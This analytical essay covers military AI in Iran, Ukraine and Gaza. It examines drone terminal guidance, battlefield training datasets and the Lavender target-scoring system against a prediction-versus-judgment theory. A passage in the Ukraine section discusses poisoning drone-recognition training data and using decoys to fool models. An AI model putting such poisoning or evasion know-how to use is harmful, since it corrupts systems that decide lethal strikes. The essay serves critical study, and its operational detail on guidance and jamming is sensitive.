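It is unknown how much outdated data hurt the campaign overall. Minab became widely known because children died there. A missile that hits an empty warehouse because of a ten-year-old file is wasted but attracts no reporters, so there could be many such cases or very few. The Pentagon could find out by comparing how often strikes based on old records and strikes based on recent detections hit what planners expected. If the two groups did equally well, Minab would look like bad luck, and the case that data was the limiting factor would be much weaker.

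### What the strikes achieved

Planners wanted the opening attack to paralyze Iran's military before it could respond. Striking a thousand targets in a day may have weakened Iran's response considerably, but it didn't paralyze the military. Within two weeks Central Command was warning Iranian civilians that their government was launching attacks from heavily populated areas, and American forces went on to carry out about 12,000 more strikes. Iran has also reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

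The campaign fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that faster targeting need not produce quick victories, but the support is modest because 38 days is not a long war. NATO's 1999 air campaign, at a much slower pace, took 78 days and won a clear political concession when Yugoslavia withdrew its forces from Kosovo, though the two wars differ too much for a direct comparison. Judging the Iran campaign requires knowing what Iran gave up, for example on its nuclear program, and whether it keeps to that. Strike counts don't measure this, because a government can lose thousands of buildings and still refuse the same terms.

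The political damage from the school strike is easier to see. The strike became a focal point of the war and led to the UN finding and months of pressure from Congress. The three senators, who also asked inspectors general to examine the Chinese ship incident, warned that such errors could weaken confidence in American intelligence. The United States relies on that confidence when it asks allies to join a war or believe its reasons for one.

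## Ukraine: plentiful data and an enemy that adapts

Goldfarb and Lindsay applied their theory to Ukraine in The National Interest in spring 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion. Two conventional armies were fighting over territory, as in many predictions of robot war, but most of the AI they could identify was used far from the front. Social media platforms used it to choose which war news people saw, and financial analysts used it to assess sanctions. Western intelligence agencies used data analytics to search satellite images and signal intercepts, and shared what they learned with Kyiv. Microsoft had probably used AI to detect Russian "wipers", programs that erase an enemy's files. Goldfarb and Lindsay concluded that AI worked in these roles because peaceful institutions supported it, that it was helping the defender slightly, and that it was prolonging the war.

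### The 2022 reading four years later

AI no longer works mainly behind the lines, and software now steers some attack drones through the end of their flight. But Goldfarb and Lindsay were right that civilian institutions supply much of the technology. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the AI in Ukraine's network of microphones for detecting drones came from Respeecher, a startup that had made synthetic voices for Hollywood. The American company Skydio first developed its tracking software for consumer drones that filmed athletes.

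The evidence that AI helps the defender is mixed. In May 2026 Russia had its first monthly net loss of territory in years, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Over the preceding months, Russia's offensive had slowed while Ukraine stepped up drone strikes on Russian supply lines. However, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* describes Russian drones striking Ukrainian supply roads near Pokrovsk in much the same way, though not necessarily with AI. Kasapoğlu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (2026) found that in August 2026 Russia still held the initiative on land and was fighting more than 200 engagements a day. Attackers and defenders both need supplies, so a weapon that hits trucks far behind the front can help either side.

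The war did last into a fifth year, in 2026, but AI in weapons can't explain most of that. Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024, and the 10,000 it ordered that year equaled about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built. Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote that time was working against the Russian military, which looks doubtful four years later. Lindsay's *The More Dismal Science* (2024) is more cautious. It describes both sides using drones in a war of attrition and says that better prediction can make an army depend more on massed firepower.

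### How drone footage becomes training data

Ukraine is a hard case for Goldfarb and Lindsay because it has plenty of the data they expected war to make scarce. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that over 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air collecting footage. DW, the German broadcaster, puts the total footage at more than two million hours, with over five terabytes added daily, while UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* gives a lower figure in its title.

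The work began in 2022 with a group of volunteers who later became the Avengers team in the Ministry of Defence. They collected video from fixed cameras along major roads, marked the Russian vehicles in it and trained models to recognize them. When Russia retreated from northern Ukraine, its vehicles stopped driving freely past the cameras. The footage and the models became much less useful, even though nobody had attacked the data. The team had to start again with drone video, in which the angle, resolution and object size all vary.

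The ministry didn't have enough staff to label the new video, so volunteers and private companies helped. The Avengers team wrote common rules for them on matters such as resolution and season, so that frames from different people would fit into one dataset. It also set aside test images that no model trains on. For a given type of tank, these include images of it in other colors, under camouflage, behind bushes and beneath an anti-drone net.

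Most of the footage comes from Delta, the military's software for putting reports from drones, sensors and troops on a shared map. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the dataset now has 5 million labeled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and drones. The ministry also says that a system trained on it processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. It gives no rate of false alarms, which matters because a system that marked 700 false targets for every 70 real ones would mostly make work for the people who check it. The ministry also can't count the vehicles that neither the software nor any person noticed, so the 70 percent probably refers to targets that someone eventually found.

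Developers mostly train small models for narrow tasks because, according to CSIS's interviewees, these are more accurate on drone footage than one large model. Small models also fit on the cheap chips that a disposable drone can carry. A company that wants to shoot down Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles but doesn't need pictures of trenches. Footage of people is also useful, and UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* mentions videos of soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to avoid a drone.

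Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies in March 2026, hoping to get better models in return, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. Britain became the first foreign government with access to the Avengers platform under an agreement in August. British companies will work inside a secure system and can't download the dataset, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Ukraine also anonymizes the footage and delays its release to protect troops who are still fighting.

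This supports the claim that data become more valuable as prediction gets easier, since governments now bargain over access to them. It also shows that properly labeled and cleaned data are scarcer than raw footage. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that it is difficult to get enough labeled and cleaned data, and that doing so, along with training the model, is "the most expensive and time consuming part" of the work. Another company's founder put more weight on quantity, since his system had learned from millions of videos. But most of the developers agreed that footage varied in quality and helped only when someone had a specific problem to solve with it.

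Russia could film the same war but organized its data more slowly. Analysts told Euromaidan Press that its systems were a patchwork, available mainly to senior commanders, and that its dependence on Western servers had kept it from saving much of its footage. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (October 2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the defense ministry had built its own platform for developers and that more than 40 organizations had joined. If that is true, Ukraine's lead may be temporary.

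### The last 500 meters

Ukraine's most common attack weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. By 2025 the Ukrainian military was using more than 200,000 of them a month, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones succeed about 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 percent. The signal can lag by two to three seconds, hills and buildings block it, and Russian troops jam it. Many jammers cover only 200 to 300 meters around a valuable target, so the pilot loses control just before impact.

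Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this last stretch. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves. The drone no longer needs a signal, so jamming the signal near the target has no effect. One such module, the TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, includes a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100. It handles the final 400 to 500 meters, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Le Monde article. Another system, VGI-9, can also hold a drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed zone, so the pilot may regain control on the other side.

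Published figures on how much this helps come from CSIS's interviews, one brigade's early results reported in DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), and test launches that RBC-Ukraine describes.

| Source | Hit rate without guidance | Hit rate with guidance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Based on interviews |
| DroneXL | 20% | 80% | Preliminary, from one brigade |
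| RBC-Ukraine | Not given | 10 hits in 10 launches | Very few launches |

These three figures don't independently confirm one another, because the brigade and the test launches both used the TFL-1, and CSIS interviewed the founder of the company that makes it. Ten hits in ten launches is also limited evidence, because a module that works 80 percent of the time would achieve that in about one in nine sets of ten launches. Defence Matters points out that nobody independent has verified the headline figures for the TFL-1. The makers haven't published how often it locks on to the wrong object.

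A hit rate also depends on where the counting starts. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before they come within range, and hits with 48 of the remaining 60. The guidance works 80 percent of the time, but only 48 percent of the drones launched hit their targets. In 2024, a drone manufacturer complained that Russian jammers along the front line in Ukraine were cutting the connection soon after launch, too early for software that guides the last 500 meters to help. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* relays an estimate by RUSI, a British defense institute, that about 10 percent of long-range strike drones reach their targets, but that figure mostly measures Russian air defenses rather than guidance.

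The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) gives the more skeptical account. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw" and said its performance on small drones near the front was mediocre. He found that it had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognize a target at 500 meters. Russia had problems too. In a video from early 2024, a Lancet loitering munition locked on to an armored vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. The institute concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale as of June 2025.

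That judgment is now out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, July 2026) reports that short-range drones with AI targeting appeared on a large scale in 2025 and that longer-range ones followed in 2026. Axe thinks the technology has largely solved the jamming problem. The longer-range drones include the American-developed Hornet, and RSIS cites 130 strikes by such drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 alone. Axe doesn't give a new hit rate, so nobody outside the military knows whether it stayed at 70 to 80 percent once thousands of ordinary units had the modules and the Russians had seen them.

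Even a much smaller gain would justify the cost. If guidance adds 20 percent to the price of a drone and raises the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent, the cost per hit falls by 70 percent. If it only doubles the hit rate, the cost per hit still falls by 40 percent.

Guidance also reduces the training pilots need. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas piloting once took many hours of practice. In the economists' terms, a good pilot's feel for a moving target is mostly prediction, though officers might call it "judgment", and a $100 module can now replace much of it.

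### Jamming, decoys and camouflage

Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted that enemies of an army that relies on AI would attack its data and its judgment. Both sides in Ukraine attack information constantly, but much of this began before AI arrived and has other purposes.

Jamming is the clearest example. Russian troops jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and they did so even when the drones carried no AI. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, according to the commander of its drone forces. Because jamming cuts the drone off from the person deciding what to do, Ukraine responded with software that relies less on that person. This fits poorly with the theory that human judgment gains value as AI spreads. An enemy can block judgment that has to travel by radio, and an army can protect itself by moving the decision into the machine or by having the person decide before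 the signal fails.

Another solution to jamming uses no AI. From mid-2024 Russia used drones that unreel a fiber-optic cable as they fly, so jammers can't affect the link and the pilot stays in control until impact. Ukraine was racing to catch up in 2025. Both armies used cable partly because machine vision wasn't ready, so the popularity of AI guidance a year later suggests that the software had improved.

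Ukrainian drones that attack targets deep inside Russia must cross a strip about 60 kilometers wide that is full of equipment for jamming and spoofing (sending false signals, usually to make a drone miscalculate its position). Some of them compare their camera images with satellite and terrain data loaded before the flight, so they don't need satellite navigation. The flight path usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defenses, and an operator of the Lyutyi, one of these drones, described receiving a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission. The final approach is still mainly manual. Automating navigation has left people with a lot of skilled work, much as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect.

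Decoys are a more direct way to give AI false data. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS claims that AI can pick out decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition. It gives no success rate for either people or machines. Sensors help in some cases. Skydio's newer drone has a thermal camera that can show whether a vehicle was running recently, and an inflatable tank has no warm engine, though an enemy could put a heater inside.

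Camouflage can also make training data outdated. Russian crews weld cages and improvised armor to their tanks, and a model trained on older images may not recognize the result, according to CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*. The cages are mainly meant to stop a drone's explosive from reaching the hull, so the effect on recognition is probably a side benefit. Ukraine's training data now include "turtle tanks", which are covered by a large shell of metal sheeting, according to Resilience Media.

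Poisoning a model's training data would be the strongest evidence for Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction, because it makes little sense against an enemy who isn't using machine learning. Homeland Security News Wire argues that it will become a serious danger as militaries mix their own data with commercial and public sources. Ukraine is exposed because some of its drone companies train on open-source footage. CSIS says this includes videos from social media, where Russia could post its own. But no confirmed case in Ukraine is widely known, and the safeguards officials describe mostly protect against leaks. Ukraine excludes companies with Russian ties, and developers encrypt the software on drones so that Russia can't copy it from a wreck.

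Russia may have secretly poisoned Ukraine's training data, but doing so may not be worth the effort. To make one percent of Ukraine's labeled frames misleading, Russia would have to corrupt 50,000 of them inside a protected system, whereas a tank crew can make the existing model less accurate by welding scrap metal onto its tank. The prediction that data become a target is therefore partly right. Data about the battlefield are under constant attack, but armies have always tried to hide from and deceive one another, and there is little sign yet that Russia has shifted its effort from other targets to Ukraine's stored data. More decoys designed specifically to fool software, or attacks on the labeling operation, would be better evidence for the prediction.

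### How fast models go out of date

Ukraine has no public schedule for retraining its models. The best available figure comes from the microphone network, which covers about 20,000 square kilometers and identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples to train a model, and then updates every station remotely. CEPA says that innovation at the front takes months, or sometimes only weeks. Models that recognize targets in images may take longer to retrain than sound models, because people have to label the images and a truck can look different in every season.

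How much enemy adaptation lowers a model's accuracy depends on how often the enemy changes compared with how quickly the army retrains. In an invented example, guided drones hit 75 percent of familiar targets but only 30 percent of targets the enemy has just altered, and retraining takes a week. If the enemy makes an effective change every eight weeks, the average hit rate is about 69 percent. If it does so every two weeks, the average falls to about 53 percent. If retraining takes eight weeks and the enemy changes every eight weeks, each retrained model is out of date by the time it is ready, and the hit rate stays at 30 percent.

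Ukraine's advantage therefore depends less on its stock of old footage than it appears to, and more on its steady supply of new, labeled footage. An ally that copied all 5 million frames today would have a useful starting point but would then fall behind. This may be why Ukraine can share so much without giving up its advantage. Even after a model performs well, people have to notice that something has changed, film it, label it and send out the update. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected this kind of work to grow.

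### A bounded problem, or less room for judgment?

Lindsay accepted in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that automation would succeed on stable, bounded problems. Terminal guidance is bounded because it covers only a few hundred meters, the goal is to hit the marked object, and the video usually shows whether the drone did. But it isn't stable, since the Russians change their jamming and the look of their vehicles within weeks or months. Ukraine automated it anyway by retraining often. The stability requirement is too strict, and a better version would be that an army can automate a changing problem if it learns faster than the problem changes.

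Ukraine also doesn't fit well with the 2020 table of military tasks, which listed targeting under sparse data. In Ukraine the data became plentiful because the army built a system to collect them. A defender of the theory can fairly say that targeting moved to the box for automation, but in 2022 Goldfarb and Lindsay still expected the most promising uses of AI to be office work and logistics, not weapons at the front.

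How much is left to human judgment depends on who picks the target. CSIS reported that engagement decisions remained with people, and UNITED24 Media said in June 2026 that Ukraine strictly keeps a person in the loop. People remotely steered the machines in the first all-robot attack, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. But the Ministry of Defence describes two common uses of models trained on its data. One is terminal guidance after an operator has picked the target. In the other, a drone goes to a set area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Under that wording, a person may or may not approve each strike. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert said in 2025 that Russia was already testing 30 to 50 swarm drones a day that select targets and strike without an operator's authorization.

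An order to attack any truck that a drone finds in a zone is prespecified judgment, which works best where the cases are alike. A Shahed flying towards a city is always worth shooting down, and a Ukrainian firm has automated 95 percent of the interception process, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. A vehicle in the strip between the two armies is also very likely to be military. And since guidance has made hits much cheaper, it matters less whether a particular truck was worth a drone. There is less and less room for case-by-case judgment in these situations, and there will be even less if Ukraine meets its aim of putting AI on every drone at the front.

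The drones that have been hitting Russian convoys since the spring of 2026 fly up to 200 kilometers, into occupied territory where civilians live and drive. One Ukrainian targeting system, ZIR, recognizes tanks and artillery but also civilian cars and minivans. More training data will help it recognize minivans more reliably, but the picture may not show whether a van is carrying ammunition or a family, and no amount of labeled data will settle how much risk to the family is acceptable. A person watching the video sees the same poor picture but may also know who uses the road, and can decide to let the van go. Whoever sets a rule to strike every van in the zone has already accepted the risk to the family.

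In a separate report, Kasapoğlu concludes more broadly that Ukraine is making war at machine speed normal and that Western armies need the networks and institutions to keep up. That may be right for the seconds between finding a target and hitting it, but the front has moved much more slowly. Neither side has won quickly, despite hundreds of thousands of drones a month and software that steers some of them through jamming. This fits what Goldfarb and Lindsay expected of wars with AI, but they thought the delay and confusion would come from a shortage of data and judgment. In Ukraine the delay seems to come at least as much from both sides having cheap drones that can find and destroy almost anything that moves near the front, so either army risks heavy losses when it advances.

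## Target lists in Gaza: judgment fixed in advance

In Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million residents, the Israeli military used software to look for people and the buildings they might be using, whereas Ukrainian drones mostly look for vehicles. According to soldiers who took part, officers decided in advance how sure they had to be about a person and how many bystanders a strike could kill, and applied those decisions to thousands of cases. This is prespecified judgment, but households in Gaza differ from one another much more than Shahed drones flying towards a city do.

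The war began after Hamas and other armed groups attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking around 250 hostage.

### Refilling the target bank

Israel kept a "target bank", a list of precise locations for Hamas tunnels, buildings and people. A Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald reported that analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. When the bank ran low early in the war, the military refilled it with Habsora, or "the Gospel", software that searches satellite images, intercepted messages and other records for sites that militants may be using. Another tool, Lavender, deals with people. Sylvia (2025) places both at the stage where analysts build target profiles, before anyone decides on a strike.

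Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was describing an operation in May 2021 and counting proposed targets rather than strikes. On 2 November 2023, the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or more than 400 a day since the war began. "Helped" could mean anything from finding a site to confirming one already on the target list.

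Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had argued for such tools in a book published under a pen name. He called people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Goldfarb and Lindsay would also say that human judgment is the binding constraint. Sariel wanted to reduce the need for it, although his book left the final decision to attack to a person.

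### How Lavender scored people

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister site Local Call that drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

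Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give the program a group of suspected militants and a much larger group whose status is unknown. The program finds traits that are common among the suspects and scores everyone else by resemblance. The traits mentioned in Sariel's book include sharing a chat group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often, but civilians who have lost their homes also change phones and move. Because the program never receives a list of confirmed civilians, its developers can't work out from the training data how often it mistakes a civilian for a militant, so someone has to check a sample by hand.

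The suspects' labels were also doubtful. A source who had worked with the data science team told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the program learned to treat an ordinary civil servant's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy.

Somebody has to choose the score at which a person becomes a target. The colonel who ran Unit 8200's data science center told an audience in 2023 that his team ranked the results and determined the threshold. B., a senior officer who used Lavender in the war, said his superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lavender's list had 37,000 names at its longest.

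Choosing a threshold implies a judgment about values, even if nobody states it. If the scores were true probabilities, which nobody has shown, an army that struck only above 90 percent would be treating a wrongful killing as at least nine times as bad as killing a militant is good. At 60 percent, the ratio falls to 1.5. In the economists' model, the decision-maker works out the values first and derives the threshold from them. By B.'s account, the number of strikes that commanders wanted determined the threshold, so civilian lives were given less weight on days with few targets.

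### What officers still checked

In earlier wars, the Israeli military had approved killing people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. After 7 October, it extended this to every member of Hamas's armed wing, according to +972 Magazine's sources. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, too many for the old method of building a case against each person.

About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90 percent of them correctly identified, and the army then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the intelligence behind it. For junior militants, officers checked only that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. B. said he had "zero added value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on each target.

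Those 20 seconds were one officer's description of his own work, but TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish state broadcaster's summary of a later investigation by +972 Magazine, reports them as the military's average. The Washington Post's sources said vetting took from three minutes to five hours. They also said the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, cut this to one at the start of the war, and sometimes required none.

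Officers also worked with fixed limits on civilian deaths. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that a strike on a junior militant was allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and that the army several times approved killing more than 100 to hit a senior commander. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, said that in 2014 the accepted figure was one civilian for a high-level militant. According to B., the limit for junior militants dropped to five after the first week, which made it hard to bomb a man at home with his family, and then rose again.

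Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) reported a separate New York Times finding that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The Times had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to Country News. Senior commanders set the limits, as the theory would predict, but those limits also let junior people do far more on their own. One of +972 Magazine's sources added about 1,200 names to "Where's Daddy?", a tracking system that alerted officers when a marked person came home. He did this on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed.

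A limit of 20 civilian deaths replaces judgment only if strikes below it go ahead automatically. If someone still weighed each of those strikes, the limit would be a safeguard. +972 Magazine's sources said that strikes on junior militants were not weighed case by case.

Any limit also depends on knowing how many people are in a building. One soldier described a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. His unit estimated how many people remained in a district by counting phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed green and the case could go to a commander. If 1,000 people normally lived in a district and the unit estimated that 200 remained, the software would show green at 20 percent. But if half the phones had no power, 400 people were there, or 40 percent, and the software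 should not have shown green. Counting children without phones would raise the number further. Human Rights Watch examined files that the military had apparently posted online by mistake and found population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

CounterVortex's *Israel uses AI to expand Gaza targeting* quotes an intelligence source from an earlier investigation as saying, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home". B., however, said that in the first week officers didn't really count the people in each house. The two sources may have been describing different kinds of strike.

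### What the military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave its side in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF (2024) published a longer explanation that June and last updated it on 19 October 2026.

| Question | What soldiers told reporters | What the military says |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people by how much they resemble militants | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
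| Who identifies a target? | Officers often accepted the software's choice of junior militants | An analyst examines every target independently, and an authorized officer approves it |
| How do officers weigh civilian deaths? | They applied one limit to a whole class of targets | They assess each strike individually, never by category |
| Did the rules change after 7 October? | Yes, a great deal | The rules of engagement changed, but the forces kept to the law |

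Much of the military's explanation describes what its procedures require, while the soldiers describe what their units did. Both could be accurate, if units ignored the procedures or commanders suspended them. The two accounts of what Lavender is are harder to reconcile. The military told The Guardian that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. A database that only cross-references intelligence doesn't fit that description, though the tool may not have been Lavender.

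RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully check the reported claims unless the military lets outsiders examine its systems. It interprets the evidence as showing that Israel used the tools more for speed than for accuracy.

### Why a 90 percent figure misleads

Suppose a program is right 90 percent of the time about both fighters and non-fighters, and 5 percent of a population of 1,000 are fighters. It would flag 45 of the 50 fighters and 95 of the 950 non-fighters, so only 45 of the 140 people on its list, about 32 percent, would be fighters. If 1 percent of the population were fighters, the share would fall to about 8 percent. The program wrongly flags only a tenth of non-fighters, but there are so many of them that they outnumber the fighters on the list.

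This example illustrates how error rates work and is not an estimate for Lavender. Lavender's 90 percent came from checking people who were already on its list, so it describes the share of the list that was right. In the invented population, a program that found 45 fighters and produced a list that was 90 percent right could flag only 5 of the 950 others, so it would have to classify about 99.5 percent of them correctly. Setting a very high threshold also makes the list more accurate, but the program then misses many fighters.

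Lavender's figure is uncertain even as a share of the list, because it came from the military's own check and nobody independent has audited it. It is also unclear what counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the sample as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere says that the other 10 percent were not members of the armed wing. A police officer could be affiliated with Hamas and still be a civilian. Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a legal analysis, warns that shifting the definition of an operative in this way undermines the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters.

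An accuracy rate measured at one threshold no longer applies once the threshold is lowered. If the first 10,000 names are 90 percent right and a lower threshold adds 10,000 that are 60 percent right, the whole list is 75 percent right, though officers may still believe it is 90 percent right. TRT Haber's summary multiplies the 10 percent error rate by the 37,000 names to get about 3,700 mistakes. That estimate holds only if the list stayed equally accurate as it grew, and it counts people wrongly marked, not people killed.

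Some errors also came after the scoring. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The name on the list was right, but the bomb hit the house of whoever had the phone. Listening for a male voice could not catch these errors.

The error rate also leaves out most of the deaths. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes from a list that is 90 percent right, and each strike kills the person named and five civilians in the house. The strikes kill 90 fighters and 510 civilians. Perfect prediction of who is a fighter would reduce the civilian deaths only to 500. A stricter judgment that limited bystander deaths to two per strike would reduce them to 210, even with the flawed list.

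Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* quotes the group's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. An Israeli strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October killed 126 to 143 civilians and 12 to 24 fighters. The count doesn't show which strikes relied on software, and looser limits could have produced the same pattern without AI. David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. The arithmetic mostly supports him, but a limit of 20 civilians does much less harm on a list of a few dozen commanders than on a list of tens of thousands, and Israel couldn't have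 produced the longer list so quickly without software.

### An army can buy less judgment

These accounts suggest that an army can respond to easier prediction by using less judgment, which is a problem for Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. One intelligence source defended doing so, saying it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander, but for a junior militant, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". That is close to the best choice in the economists' companion model for a person with too many cases.

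In the model, though, the person who decides also bears the loss from a bad decision. When an army kills the wrong man, his family bears most of the loss. +972 Magazine's sources said that the military used unguided bombs on junior militants to save expensive ones, so a mistaken strike cost the military little money. If a list is 90 percent right and a half-hour check of each name would catch every mistake, checking 100 names would take 50 hours and catch 10 mistakes, or five hours for each wrongful strike prevented. An army that skips the check acts as if a man and the people in his house were worth less than five hours of an analyst's time.

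Defenders of Israel say it had no time to check everyone on the list fully. In an opinion article for Israel National News, Amy Neustein argued that the hostages, foreign pressure to end the war quickly and threats on several other fronts made full human review impractical, and that the alternative might have been cruder attacks. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's target center. If 100 of them had each checked names for 12 hours a day, spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken about 15 days, and spending five hours on each would have taken about five months. So Israel could not have investigated everyone on the list thoroughly in time, but it could have marked fewer people or done much more to check each one than listen for a male voice.

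Some of the pressure came from above. According to TRT Haber, the chief of staff told the cabinet 48 hours into the campaign that the military had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000.

B. offered a different defense, saying he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Soldiers in that state may well judge badly, which the economic model doesn't allow for. But the people who set the limits on civilian deaths had been through the same attack, and several of the sources described the mood of those weeks as vengeful. Fixing a judgment in advance keeps a later officer's anger from changing it, but the judgment still reflects any anger felt by the people who made it.

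Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* reports that the sociologist Anthony King interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli defense technology sectors and concluded that AI is supporting people rather than replacing them. But AI can support people across an organization and still replace their judgment in a particular decision. The target center had many people working in it, and some of them were approving names they knew almost nothing about.

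### What skipping judgment cost

A defender of the theory can reply that judgment is still valuable, and that an army that skips it will waste weapons, miss warnings, face prosecutions or lose allies. What followed in Gaza supports only part of this.

The military drawbacks of the mass bombing of junior militants are hard to determine. One source, E., said the bombing lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other sources describe a longer campaign, and the approval to rely on Lavender came only about two weeks into the war. If E. is right about why the bombing stopped, doubts about the targets were not the main reason.

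Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told The Washington Post that the faster Israel could find and remove enemy capabilities, the shorter the war would be and the fewer people would die. In the war's twentieth month, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) asked in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* why this way of fighting had not led Hamas to capitulate. They argue that armies confuse efficiency, which saves time and labor, with efficacy, which achieves the aim of the war. Gaza fits that argument, though it doesn't show that more careful targeting would have won the war.

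There is better evidence of harm to Israeli intelligence, which began before the war. Under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists and closed some groups that didn't work on data mining. By October 2023, 60 percent of its staff had engineering or technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier. Its software struggled with slang. Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the system couldn't tell which they meant. Low-level analysts could once take warnings straight to senior commanders, but before the attack, an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plan for breaking through the border couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

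Two former senior commanders said that the focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise. They said this after a disaster, when people look for someone to blame, and the unit might have missed the warning anyway. In the economists' terms, the analyst made a prediction that Hamas would attack. The episode is good evidence that an army needs such analysts, but it is little evidence about the value of knowing what a strike is worth.

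South Africa has accused Israel of genocide before the International Court of Justice. The case also raises the question of whether software chose bombing targets. According to the Lieber Institute's analysis, a UN commission has concluded that Israel committed genocide. Israel rejects the charge. TRT Haber's summary says that by August 2026 the Israeli military had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had stood trial. It also says the military recorded everyone it killed after a Lavender match as a terrorist. If that is true, the military cannot use those records to measure its own error rate.

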